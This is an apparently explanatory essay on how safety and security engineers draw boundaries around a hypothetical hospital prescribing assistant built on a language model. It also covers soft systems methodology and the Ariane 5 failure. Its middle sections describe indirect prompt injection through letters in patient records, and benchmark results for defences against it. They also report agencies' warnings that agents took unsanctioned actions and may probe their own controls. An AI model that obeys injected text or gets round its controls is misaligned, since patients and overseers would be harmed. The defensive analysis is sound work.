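The drafting model belongs at level C. The report's example of that level is AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system, and a worse drafting model would raise the demand on the checker by sending it dangerous drafts more often. A general-purpose model is probably Class III for prescribing, since there is no agreed list of properties that would make its drafts safe. The table therefore has no recommended method for the assistant. Adding a second model as a checker wouldn't help, because that model would be at level A1.

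Projects have an incentive to claim level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) claims it for a system that helps operators respond to hydrogen leaks during ship refuelling. One AI model estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, and another forecasts how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds, so that operators can act before an emergency shutdown becomes necessary. Conventional logic triggers the shutdown when the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn, regardless of the AI forecast.

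This is a sensible design, and a wrong forecast can't switch the shutdown off. The classification is more doubtful, because the system is meant to make shutdowns rarer. That changes the demand on a safety system, which matches the report's example of level C. The AI and the shutdown can also use the same sensor readings, so if a sensor reads low, the operators may see a reassuring forecast while the shutdown fails to trigger. The researchers tested their models on data from an open-ended channel, not a ship, so the design's performance in service is still unknown.

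ISO and the IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 contains worked examples, and its committee draft closed for comments on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. BSI says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as a committee draft, so engineers have guidance but no published requirements to meet. ISO is also revising Part 9 of ISO 26262, which contains the decomposition rules (ISO, 2018).

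### Why the trace stops at the model

Engineers can allocate a requirement to an AI system as a whole. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how they add AI-related safety requirements to the usual ISO 26262 cycle under the car industry's ISO/PAS 8800. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources of those requirements, including the input space definition, safety analyses and weaknesses discovered in operation. Allocating requirements to the elements within the AI system is harder.

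The dose-limit checker implements the requirement "block any dose above the maximum" with a comparison in the code and a row in a table. A tester can try doses just below and just above the limit. If the test fails, a programmer knows where to look and can usually correct the digoxin row without changing the insulin row.

A trained model has no such row. TR 5469 explains that the training data take the place of a written specification, so there are no individual statements to trace. Engineers also cannot separate one behaviour from another. Adding training examples to correct one dangerous error may alter how the model handles other risks, and nobody can verify each correction separately. For example, extra training examples about failing kidneys that teach a model to lower digoxin doses might also lead it to lower antibiotic doses for patients who need the full amount.

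Researchers can sometimes find structures inside a network that influence an answer. The report says explanations based on these structures can help with verification, but warns that explaining the processes in some layers doesn't justify a safety claim when unexplained processes in other layers could override the explained ones. The British defence standard likewise accepts another kind of argument where tracing into machine learning is impossible.

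The hospital's prompt can give a false impression of traceability. If it contains the line "reduce digoxin when the kidneys are failing", the team can link its requirement to that line. But the line is an input to the model, so the link doesn't show that the model follows it. Only tests of complete drafts can show that, and the team has to repeat them after every change to the prompt or the model.

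### Moving the requirement to a simpler part

Engineers usually assign the strict requirement to an element simple enough to analyse and use the model for the rest. TR 5469 describes several ways to do this. A monitor can check for unsafe behaviour and switch to a conventional back-up. A supervisory function, sometimes called a **safety cage**, can confine the AI's output to a safe range. Engineers can also run several models and combine their outputs.

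The dose-limit checker is a safety cage. A cage works well when simple software can calculate what is dangerous from things it can measure. A hydrogen fire risk meets this condition, because a sensor can measure the gas's concentration and chemists know at what concentrations it burns. An excessive digoxin dose for a patient's kidney function comes close, given a reliable test result and an agreed dosing table. A wrong choice of drug does not meet the condition, because detecting it requires interpreting the diagnosis, and a checker that could do so would be nearly as complicated as the model.

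The report also warns that a tight cage can make the AI pointless. If the checker accepts only the one dose its own formula gives, the hospital might as well use the formula. That may be the right decision for digoxin, and the model would then draft just the wording and the timing.

Where no simple checker exists, the requirement usually goes to a person. TR 5469 is cautious about this too, because a supervisor can add new risks. In its example, a self-driving car slows for black ice. The driver hasn't noticed the ice, can't see why the car is so slow, and takes over.

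### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Placing several checks after a model is attractive because their failure rates seem to multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model drafts a dangerous order 1 time in 1,000, the checker misses 1 dangerous draft in 100 and the pharmacist misses 1 in 20. If the failures are independent, the chance that an order is dangerous and gets through is:

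1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000,000

Now suppose that in 10% of dangerous drafts a shared cause, such as a wrongly dated kidney result, defeats both checks. In the other 90% they fail independently as before. The chance becomes:

1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/100 × 1/20) ≈ 1/10,000

In a hospital with 1,000 orders a day, the shared cause raises the rate of dangerous orders from one in five and a half years to one every ten days. Making the checker ten times better would barely change this, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. The risk would roughly halve if the shared cause affected half as many drafts. It would have to affect only about 1 dangerous draft in 2,000 to add no more risk than the independent failures.

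The example also shows how tests can mislead. With the shared cause present, the checker misses about 11% of all dangerous drafts. A team could measure a miss rate of 1% only if its tests left that cause out, for instance by using invented patients whose records are always up to date. The hospital should therefore test the checks together, on realistic records that include the usual kinds of mistakes.

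The 1 in 1,000 figure for the model also needs evidence. American defence engineers have traditionally set the probability of a software error to one when no analysis supports a lower figure. A hospital that did this for the model would calculate a probability of 1 in 2,000, even with independent checks.

### Do models and people fail independently?

If a hospital has a second company's model review the drafts, the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, random guesses would match a third of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated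 errors even when they shared neither.

Those models are now old, and they weren't tested on prescriptions. The result also doesn't directly measure how often the reviewer misses an error the drafter makes, which is what a hospital needs to know. But a reviewer that would have chosen the same wrong dose is unlikely to flag it. The hospital therefore can't multiply the two models' separate error rates, and better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

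TR 5469 recommends several kinds of diversity, including in training data, development teams and problem formulation. The hospital can't arrange much of this diversity between two models it buys, because it doesn't know what data they share. It can more easily give the reviewer a different task, such as working out a dose from the record without seeing the draft.

People have different weaknesses from models, which should help them catch a model's errors, but measurements don't support the illustration's miss rate of 1 in 20. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, junior pharmacists working unaided missed 45% of the bad prescriptions. At that rate, even with no shared cause of failure, the illustration gives about 1 dangerous order in 220,000 instead of 1 in 2 million. But the 45% measures how often pharmacists miss doctors' errors. The experiment tested them on a machine's errors only through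 the tool's false alarms, and they accepted a third of those.

Independence also requires the pharmacist to be as likely to catch an error after seeing the model's answer as before. In Ong and colleagues' study, pharmacists did worse on inappropriate dosing with a model's help, which gives some reason to doubt this, though the drop could be chance. The hospital could test it by adding known errors to a test version of the approval screen and comparing two groups of pharmacists. One group would see the draft first, and the other would see only the patient's record and write down a dose before the draft appears. If the second group catches many more errors, writing down a dose first may be worth the extra time for digoxin and other drugs where a small excess can kill.

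## Trust boundaries in security and system boundaries in safety

Multiplying the miss rates of a model, a checker and a pharmacist makes sense only if dangerous drafts arise by chance. An attacker who wants a harmful order to reach the ward would look for a case that the checks don't cover. To defend against attackers, security engineers use a different kind of boundary called a **trust boundary**, which is a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that have different privileges or owners.

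According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, software often has to authenticate a request that crosses a trust boundary, which means establishing who sent it, and then check that the sender has permission. It may also have to treat incoming data as untrusted, and validate or block it. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* lists a connection to a third-party service as an example, and the hospital's link to its model provider is such a connection.

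The term "trust boundary" has several meanings. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* takes three from an academic paper (levels of trust, assumptions about what attackers can do, and where software runs) and adds a fourth, a control that separates parties. *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*, on the same blog, says some students found the word "trust" so confusing that a new edition of a textbook on the subject drops it. The post also notes that people use "boundary" for a location, for the policy that should apply there, and for the mechanism that enforces the policy. A hospital, for example, can easily have a location and a policy for it without a mechanism to enforce that policy.

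### Finding trust boundaries with a data-flow diagram

**Threat modelling** is a methodical review of a design to find security flaws. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues describe the version Microsoft developed. Engineers first draw a data-flow diagram, with circles for running programs, parallel lines for stored data, rectangles for people and outside systems, and arrows for data in motion. They then add dotted lines between trusted and untrusted parts.

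In their example, a company's sales staff send accounting files to a server, which analyses them and stores the results in a database. The first diagram shows nobody reading the database, because the customer never mentioned readers. Hernan and colleagues add the readers, even though a designer might call them out of scope, because a security analysis has to cover whoever can see the results. They also replace the detailed drawing of the sales staff's computers with a plain rectangle. An attacker who controls one of those computers can send anything, so the server's designers can't rely on the software there to behave as intended.

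Engineers next check each element for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell **STRIDE**:

| Threat | Meaning | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Someone requests a draft in a doctor's name |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters a kidney result |
| Repudiation | Denying an action afterwards | Someone denies approving an order, and no log can settle it |
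| Information disclosure | Leaking data | A draft includes another patient's diagnosis |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | The assistant is too overloaded to draft urgent orders |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | An order reaches the ward without a pharmacist's approval |

All six STRIDE threats apply to programs. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. People and outside systems are open to spoofing and repudiation.

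The checklist helps beginners most. Microsoft warns that the checklist can miss design flaws that people find only by thinking like an attacker. Hernan and colleagues concede that they can't prove a system secure by protecting each part, because joining parts often breaks an assumption one of them relied on. Safety engineers have the same difficulty with ordinary interface faults.

### Zones, conduits and authorization boundaries

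IEC 62443 is the international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Engineers using it first identify the "system under consideration", which is much like a system of interest, and then divide it into **zones**, groups of equipment with the same security requirements. The communication channels between zones form **conduits**, which have their own requirements. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Under the series, engineers also separate safety-related equipment from the rest, so a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system would have its own zone.

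US federal agencies use a third convention, the **authorization boundary**. NIST's guidance defines it to include all the components that a senior official authorises for operation and to exclude connected systems that have their own authorisation. The official accepts the risk of operating everything inside the boundary.

Of the three, the authorization boundary is the closest to a safety engineer's system boundary, because it marks what someone is responsible for. A trust boundary marks where one part of a system should stop trusting another. An authorization boundary or the boundary in a safety case can therefore contain many trust boundaries.

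### Why the two kinds of line come apart

A safety analyst worries about bad data wherever it comes from. Some of Microsoft's older advice to its engineers gives the opposite rule of thumb, that data is a concern only if it has crossed a trust boundary. In the digoxin example, an outdated kidney result passes from the hospital's record system to the hospital's retrieval layer. If the security team puts both in one trusted area and follows the rule, it will ignore the flow that could kill the patient. Hernan and colleagues would instead spend more effort on exposed flows but still examine the others, partly because a modeller may have put the boundary in the wrong place.

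The two fields also treat the environment differently. A safety analyst can often estimate how frequently each condition *e* occurs, *p*(*e*), and the chance of harm when it does, *h*(*e*). The overall chance of harm is then:

Σ *p*(*e*) × *h*(*e*)

An attacker chooses the condition, so a security analyst has to consider the worst one that the attacker can bring about:

max *h*(*e*)

Suppose one combination of patient facts in a billion makes the model draft a fatal dose. At 1,000 requests a day, the hospital would encounter that combination by chance about once every 2,700 years, and a safety team could reasonably ignore it. But someone who knew of the flaw and could influence a patient's record might trigger it tomorrow. Hernan and colleagues use the same odds to explain why a flaw that hardly matters in ordinary use can matter a lot for security.

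Likelihood still matters in security, because attackers have limited time and money and most have no interest in a particular hospital. But past frequencies predict their behaviour poorly, because attackers change their plans when defences or rewards change. ISO 26262's exposure classes are therefore hard to reuse for security, since an attacker can make a very rare situation certain. STPA is easier to apply to security because it already assumes a worst-case environment.

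### Analysing accidents and attacks together

**STPA-Sec**, the security extension of STPA, uses the same steps but adds deliberate causes to the loss scenarios. The pharmacist might approve the wrong dose of digoxin because the laboratory was slow, as before, or because somebody altered the result. The safety constraint is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ, because showing pending tests on the approval screen doesn't help with a forged result.

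*SAFE and Secure* describes SAFE, a hazard analysis method that covers both safety and security. The method separates an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause, and it makes analysts write down assumptions that other methods leave implicit. Netkachova and Bloomfield use the slogan "If it's not secure, it's not safe" in *Security Informed Safety* to summarize the case for analyzing safety and security together.

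Joint analysis also exposes conflicts between security and safety. A security team may want the assistant to stop whenever it detects something suspicious, but stopping may delay an urgent antibiotic, which is also a hazard. The hospital can have both protections only if doctors can still place orders by hand, and remember how to, while the assistant is off.

Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, tried STPA-Sec in a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University. The imagined system was a swarm of drones monitoring a military base's perimeter, with an AI agent that let one person supervise the swarm. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attackers, who had incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version.

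Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders put loss of life first and the attackers put loss of sensitive information first. The defenders missed one hazard that the attackers found, a drone becoming uncontrollable. The defenders had anticipated ten of the attackers' 21 proposed attacks. Three attacks succeeded and seven partly succeeded.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks and keeps attackers from concentrating on the AI model alone, a common weakness in tests of generative AI. No team used a different method, so the exercise can't show whether STPA-Sec works better than ordinary threat modelling. The defenders missed 11 of 21 attacks, so their finished analysis was not a complete list.

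### Both lines on the prescribing assistant

Suppose the safety boundary encloses the configured system and its pharmacist. The main trust boundaries are in very different places:

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | What enforces it | Position relative to the safety boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and assistant | Requests | Login and a check of the doctor's role | On the edge |
| Outside authors and the patient record | Letters, patients' messages, other hospitals' results | Staff check the sender, but seldom every sentence | Outside |
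| Hospital and model provider | Prompts go out, drafts come back | Encryption, access keys and the contract | Through the middle |
| Hospital's instructions and retrieved text | Anything that somebody wrote in the record | Nothing | Inside the model's input |
| Assistant and ward | Approved orders | The record system accepts only orders that a pharmacist approved | On the edge |

The trust boundary with the provider passes through the assistant because the model is one of the assistant's elements but runs on another company's servers. The hospital is responsible for how the drafts affect patients, yet its software should check each draft as it would check input from an untrusted source. Patient data also leaves the hospital at this boundary. Microsoft notes that privacy rules sometimes forbid health information from crossing a trust boundary, so the hospital's lawyers may care about this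 boundary more than its safety engineers do.

### The boundary inside the prompt

The fourth boundary is specific to language models. Suppose another clinic sends a letter about a patient, and the retrieval layer copies it into the prompt below the hospital's standing instructions. The hospital intends the letter only as information, but if a sentence in it is worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. Security engineers call this **prompt injection**, and call it indirect when the text comes from someone with no direct access to the system.

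Ordinary databases had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never run data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process keeps the two apart.

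David C compares a model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges gets to act on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage instead. The worst case to plan for is an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can use.

A data-flow diagram can easily hide this boundary. Analysts draw trust boundaries across the arrows between parts, but the hospital's instructions and the clinic's letter reach the model along the same arrow, labelled "prompt". An analyst has to ask who wrote each piece of text on that arrow, and dozens of people outside the hospital may have written parts of a patient record.

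### Restoring the line outside the model

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes several families of defence. Some try to strengthen the boundary between trusted and untrusted text within the model's input, by marking untrusted text or training the model to give it less weight. Others use a filter to detect suspicious text. Another family enforces the boundary with software outside the model.

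The first two have done poorly in some tests. On one set of everyday tasks in *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks, attacks against an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 90.5% of the time. Reminding the model about untrusted text lowered this only to 82.5%. A filter called PIGuard lowered it to 19%, but the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack fell from 40% to 5%, even though PIGuard was trained to avoid blocking harmless text. GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, which may resist attacks better.

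Defences outside the model include CaMeL, by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, which derives the permitted flow of steps and data from the user's trusted request. A doctor's request to restart digoxin might permit the assistant to fetch one patient's facts, draft one digoxin order and submit it for review. An instruction in a letter then could not add an order for another patient, however the model interpreted it. Another design, Fides, uses information flow control, labelling data for confidentiality and integrity. The labels can spread too far, because a single untrusted letter may cause everything the model writes after reading it to be labelled untrusted. If a hospital sent every draft with that label for special review, it might soon have to review all drafts this way.

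The benchmark results for this family are much better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for one such defence, which can run without changing the agent. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB.

Even a 1% attack success rate is not a failure rate in the safety engineer's sense, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Attackers can also adapt to a defence. In *AutoDojo*'s everyday tasks, one filter on GPT-4o-mini let through 15% of a fixed set of attacks but 47% of the generated ones. Although this result is for a filter rather than a defence outside the model, it is a good reason to distrust any low figure from a fixed set of attacks.

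*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* points out that the guarantees also depend on rules that somebody writes in advance. The hospital could take some of these rules from the safety constraints in its STPA.

Such rules control what the assistant does more easily than what its drafts contain. If a letter falsely states that a patient tolerated a high dose, the model can use that statement exactly as the hospital intended and still draft a harmful order. The letter contains no instruction to block, so the hospital would have to establish whether the statement is true or stop letting unverified letters influence doses.

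### What security agencies advise

Government advice also favours controls outside the model. David C recommends safeguards that don't use a language model, and repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, this rule would prevent the assistant from submitting a draft after reading an outside letter. The hospital could divide the work between two models. One, with no tools, would read letters and fill in a fixed form, and the other would draft orders from the form.

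In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC published interim advice on agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC tells organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into a model. It advises them to isolate higher-risk agents, block network connections by default where possible, and give each agent its own identity and only the credentials it needs. The NCSC also warns that an agent may find weaknesses in the controls around it, so designers can't assume that every threat comes from outside.

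Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which recommends STPA and STPA-Sec for analysing agents because security problems often come from interactions between parts. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Prescribing is neither, so a strict reading would rule out the assistant. The hospital could reply that the assistant is hardly an autonomous agent, because it follows a fixed sequence of steps, cannot approve orders and leaves the last step to a pharmacist. That is reasonable for the present design, but the argument would fail if the hospital later let the assistant choose its own tools or send routine orders straight to the ward.

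## Boundary critique and soft systems methodology

Safety and security engineers draw different boundaries around the prescribing assistant, but both start from a purpose someone has already chosen for it, which is to draft medication orders. Some systems thinkers argue that choosing a purpose and a boundary is a value judgement as well as a technical one, because it determines whose problems count.

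The American philosopher C. West Churchman held that people's values determine whom and what they include in a system. As Midgley explains in *The Systemic Intervention Approach*, Churchman concluded that the most ethical practice is to widen the boundary to include as many people's concerns as the analyst can still make sense of.

Werner Ulrich, who built on Churchman's work, objected that this widening never ends. Any description of a system leaves something out, and when people act on the description, the omissions benefit some of them more than others. Ulrich proposed **boundary critique**, in which analysts state their boundary judgements openly and the people affected by the results can challenge those judgements. His framework for doing this, **critical systems heuristics**, dates from 1983.

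### Ulrich's twelve questions

In *Critical Systems Heuristics* (2020), Ulrich and Reynolds set out twelve questions in four groups, on motivation, power (which they call control), knowledge and legitimacy. Each question has two forms, one about what is the case and one about what ought to be. For the prescribing assistant, the answers might be:

| Group | Question | What is | What ought to be |
|---|---|---|---|
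| Motivation | 1. Who benefits? | Doctors | Patients first |
| | 2. What is the purpose? | Faster orders | The right drug at the right time |
| | 3. What measures success? | Minutes saved | Harmful orders that reach patients |
| Power | 4. Who decides? | Hospital managers | Managers, but pharmacists can suspend the assistant |
| | 5. What do they control? | Prompt, permissions, staffing | Also the model version |
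| | 6. What is outside their control? | The provider's updates | An independent investigator's findings |
| Knowledge | 7. Who counts as an expert? | Software team, pharmacists | Also nurses and patients |
| | 8. What expertise counts? | Software testing, pharmacology | Also how wards work at night |
| | 9. What gives assurance of success? | The pharmacist's approval | Measured results on the wards |
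| Legitimacy | 10. Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? | Nobody | A patients' representative |
| | 11. What chance do they have to object? | A complaint after the harm | A request for an order written without the assistant |
| | 12. Where can people reconcile opposing views? | Nowhere | A committee that can change the rules |

A hospital manager might fill in the last column differently. Ulrich and Reynolds intend the questions to help people notice where the two columns differ, and where their own answers differ from other people's, rather than to produce correct answers.

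The ninth question is especially useful for safety work because Ulrich and Reynolds warn against false guarantors, sources of assurance that don't deserve the trust people put in them. A pharmacist's approval could be a false guarantor, given how many bad prescriptions the junior pharmacists missed in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

The answers also depend on one another. If patients replace doctors as the main beneficiaries, minutes saved is no longer an adequate measure of success, and the hospital needs people who know what happens on the wards. Ulrich and Reynolds describe a similar dependence between boundaries, facts and values. If the boundary ends at the pharmacist's approval, nobody needs to know what ward staff gave the patient at noon. If the boundary includes the ward, that fact matters and may change people's opinion of the whole project.

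Ulrich and Reynolds tried the questions in an 18-month project in Guyana to help Makushi communities take part in decisions about their wetlands, partly through mapping software. When 18 participants used the questions to discuss land-use plans, relatively few answered those about legitimacy, which in Makushi culture rests with village elders. Ulrich and Reynolds report that using the questions gradually shifted the project's focus from the software to whose concerns the maps should show. They also admit that the project had set out to build tools for its sponsor before finding out what the users needed.

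### Checkland's soft systems methodology

Peter Checkland came to a similar view after his attempts to use systems engineering failed. In *Soft Systems Methodology*, Checkland (2000) recalls that a director of the British Aircraft Corporation asked his team at Lancaster University to improve the Concorde project. The team defined "a system to carry out the project" and assumed that the project was about engineering. The team could equally have treated Concorde as a political project, since Britain was trying to join the European Common Market and President de Gaulle regarded the aircraft as a test of Britain's sincerity. A model built on that view would have had different parts and a different measure of success.

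**Soft systems methodology** (SSM) therefore treats a system as a device for thinking about a situation, not as an object in the world. Checkland and Poulter (2010), in a chapter also called *Soft Systems Methodology*, describe four activities, which people can repeat and overlap:

1. **Find out about the situation.** The analyst draws a **rich picture**, an informal sketch of the people, structures, viewpoints and disputes involved. In one example, a head teacher has to decide who should provide school meals. The picture shows parents who want healthier food, pupils who want burgers, and a chairman of governors who urges the school to run its own catering and happens to manage a catering company. The analyst also studies who has power and how they use it.
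2. **Build models of purposeful activity.** Each model takes one declared point of view and starts from a **root definition**, a statement of the form "do P by Q in order to help achieve R".
3. **Compare the models with the real situation.** For each activity in a model, people ask whether anybody does it, who, how, and how else they could do it.
4. **Agree on action.** Checkland and Poulter look for an accommodation, meaning a version of the situation that people with conflicting views can all live with. They consider real consensus rare.

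The CATWOE checklist helps analysts write a root definition. The letters stand for customers (whom the activity benefits or harms), actors (who carry it out), transformation (what it changes into what), worldview (the belief that makes it worthwhile), owner (who could stop it) and environment (the constraints it takes as given).

### Two root definitions of the prescribing assistant

Two people at the hospital could define the assistant like this:

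- **A time-saver for doctors:** a system owned by the medical director to draft routine medication orders, by having a model turn short requests into complete drafts, in order to give doctors more time with patients.
- **A safeguard for patients:** a system owned by the head of pharmacy to keep unsuitable doses from patients, by checking every order against the patient's present condition until the ward gives the drug, in order to reduce harm from medicines.

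| | Time-saver | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Doctors gain time; pharmacists have more drafts to check | Patients are safer; doctors wait longer for some orders |
| Actors | Doctors, software team | Pharmacists, nurses, laboratory staff |
| Transformation | A request with no draft becomes a request with a draft | An unchecked order becomes a checked order |
| Worldview | Writing routine orders wastes doctors' time | Any person or machine can get a dose wrong |
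| Owner | Medical director | Head of pharmacy |
| Environment | Pharmacists' review, laboratory delays, prescribing law | Whoever or whatever writes the orders, prescribing law |
| Inside the boundary | Retrieval layer, model, submission tool | Dose-limit checker, approval screen, pharmacist, laboratory reporting, the ward's final check |

The two boundaries contain almost entirely different things. The model was an element of the assistant under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 because the assistant's purpose was to draft orders. The safeguard doesn't need a model, since pharmacists could check handwritten orders the same way. The tool in Liu and colleagues' experiment reviewed prescriptions that doctors had already written, so it is closer to the safeguard than to the time-saver. Drawing the boundary around what designers control, as STPA does, would not decide between the two boundaries either, because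 the medical director and the head of pharmacy control different things.

The definitions also lead people to judge the same events differently. If easier drafting leads doctors to request more orders, the increase is a success under the time-saver definition but a danger under the safeguard definition, because the pharmacist has less time to check each order. Slow laboratory reporting is a fixed condition under the first definition and a fault to correct under the second.

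In the comparison stage, staff would find that the safeguard includes rechecking an approved order when a new test result arrives, which nobody at the hospital does. STPA revealed the same gap. The root definitions may explain it, since a team building a time-saver would think its work was finished once the doctor had a draft.

The hospital can reach an accommodation without declaring one definition correct. For example, it might keep quick drafting for most drugs while doctors accept a delay for digoxin and other high-risk drugs. When no accommodation is possible, somebody has to decide whose view takes priority. Drexel University's teaching page *Root Definitions* tells analysts to state explicitly who wins and who loses.

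Berrisford notes in *Checkland and Soft Systems* that the CATWOE checklist may underplay inputs and suppliers. This matters to a hospital buying a model because the provider can change the model overnight. The table above omits the provider, so the hospital should add a row for suppliers.

### People whom a boundary marginalises

Midgley studies conflict between groups that draw different boundaries. If one group draws a narrow boundary and another a wider one, some people and issues lie between the two, in what Midgley calls the marginal area. Each group has its own values, and the conflict centres on these marginal people and issues. The conflict can become stable when language and routine give them either a "sacred" status, which makes them hard to ignore, or a "profane" one, which makes it acceptable to dismiss them.

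Suppose the hospital's software team considers only doctors, pharmacists and the software, while a patients' group also considers patients who want to question their prescriptions. If staff call these patients difficult and send their complaints to an office that never talks to the software team, this routine keeps them in the margin. A rule that the team must answer every complaint about a draft would have the opposite effect.

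Midgley and two colleagues used boundary critique in a project to reduce waste at a food company in the Niger Delta. Such a project would typically have stayed within the company's premises, but the researchers also spoke to leaders of the surrounding community. They learned that the company was dumping animal waste, including carcasses, near people's homes. Managers had already moved the dump once but didn't know what else to do.

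In workshops with the company and the community, the researchers looked for another solution. A government interviewee suggested turning the waste into biogas to run a generator, which would also help with the power cuts that were killing chicks in the incubators. The company produced too little waste for this, so its management approved an investment to double chicken production. Midgley reports that the plan dealt with the dumping, created local jobs and made the electricity supply more reliable. Even this wider boundary left some interests out, since no one in Midgley's account represents the chickens, and Ulrich and Reynolds include non-human nature among those who may need a witness.

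### Objections and replies

Anyone can ask who speaks for the patients, but planners can ignore the question. According to Midgley, Ulrich's reply is that citizens whom planners ignore may use "polemic" to embarrass them into a proper discussion. td-net's *Emancipatory boundary critique* quotes one of Ulrich's examples, in which somebody doubts that everyone in a region has the means and skills to adopt a new farming method, and asks whether the plan will serve only those who do. The questioner needs no expertise in agriculture to show that the planners have chosen whom to serve.

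But embarrassment works only on people who care what their audience thinks. In the Nigerian case, environmental health inspectors could impose rising fines, which gave the company a financial reason to listen. The questions are likely to achieve more when a regulator, a court or a contract backs them.

SSM faces a similar objection, because its analysts look for changes that are "culturally feasible" for the people involved. Checkland and Poulter recall that in the early 1970s, no change in a British acute hospital could succeed without the support of senior consultants. Proposing only what such people will accept may leave their power untouched. Checkland and Poulter do ask analysts to investigate power and to consider people besides the client who commissioned the study, which makes a ward nurse harder to overlook but doesn't give the nurse a say in the decision.

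Critics also object that boundary critique has no stopping rule, since there is always someone further outside the boundary to consult. Ulrich replies that analysts should be judged by how openly they treat their boundaries, not by how much they include. Midgley argues that the need to act forces people to settle on a boundary that is "good enough", and that they should discuss what counts as good enough. An SSM study can end when people reach an accommodation.

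These replies explain how a discussion can end, but not how to tell whether it ended too soon. A hospital with a launch date could declare its boundary good enough before speaking to any patients. It could reduce this risk by using STPA's rule to choose a provisional boundary, then asking everyone outside that boundary Ulrich's tenth question.

Engineers may also object that neither method produces testable requirements. Drexel University concedes in its teaching material that SSM doesn't analyse in detail what a computer system should do, though it helps people understand why. SSM does require measures of whether an activity works, uses few resources and serves its larger aim, but Checkland and Poulter find that groups struggle to supply them.

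The usual reply is to combine these methods with others. Midgley accepts that exploring boundaries doesn't by itself tell people what to do, and has combined Ulrich's questions with a planning method in work on services for children living on the streets. Becker's *Critical Systems Thinking and Design* describes combining the questions with a standard method for writing requirements in software design.

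The hospital could do the same with its answer to the eleventh question. If patients can object only after they have been harmed, the team might write this requirement: "A nurse or patient can put an approved order on hold, and a pharmacist reviews it within 30 minutes." A tester can place a hold at 3 a.m. and see whether anyone responds.

### Uses in AI safety

In AI safety, similar ideas have influenced hazard analysis. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA to AI systems and found its usual first step too narrow in case studies. Conflicting values and the social setting affected both the losses analysts identified and the boundaries they drew. The resulting lists of losses included poor performance and social harms as well as physical harms such as injury to premature babies. The study recommends research with affected communities as one way to identify losses, alongside existing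 lists of harms and industry regulations. The case studies don't establish that the longer lists made the systems safer.

Ulrich's tenth question could also apply to the study of loss of control inside an AI developer. That study left deaths to a separate analysis, and the researchers would have to say who will do it.

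## Accidents caused by wrong assumptions at a boundary

People can explicitly agree on a boundary and still be wrong about what lies beyond it. Such mistakes contributed to the loss of a European rocket, an American Mars probe and two Boeing airliners. In each case, official investigators also examined why nobody had caught the mistake.

### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded less than a minute into its flight. It carried two identical inertial reference systems, which calculated its orientation and motion. Their software was almost unchanged from that of the previous model, Ariane 4.

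Part of that software aligned the unit while the rocket stood on the launch pad. On Ariane 4, engineers let the alignment run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that they could restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), alignment serves no purpose once a rocket has left the pad.

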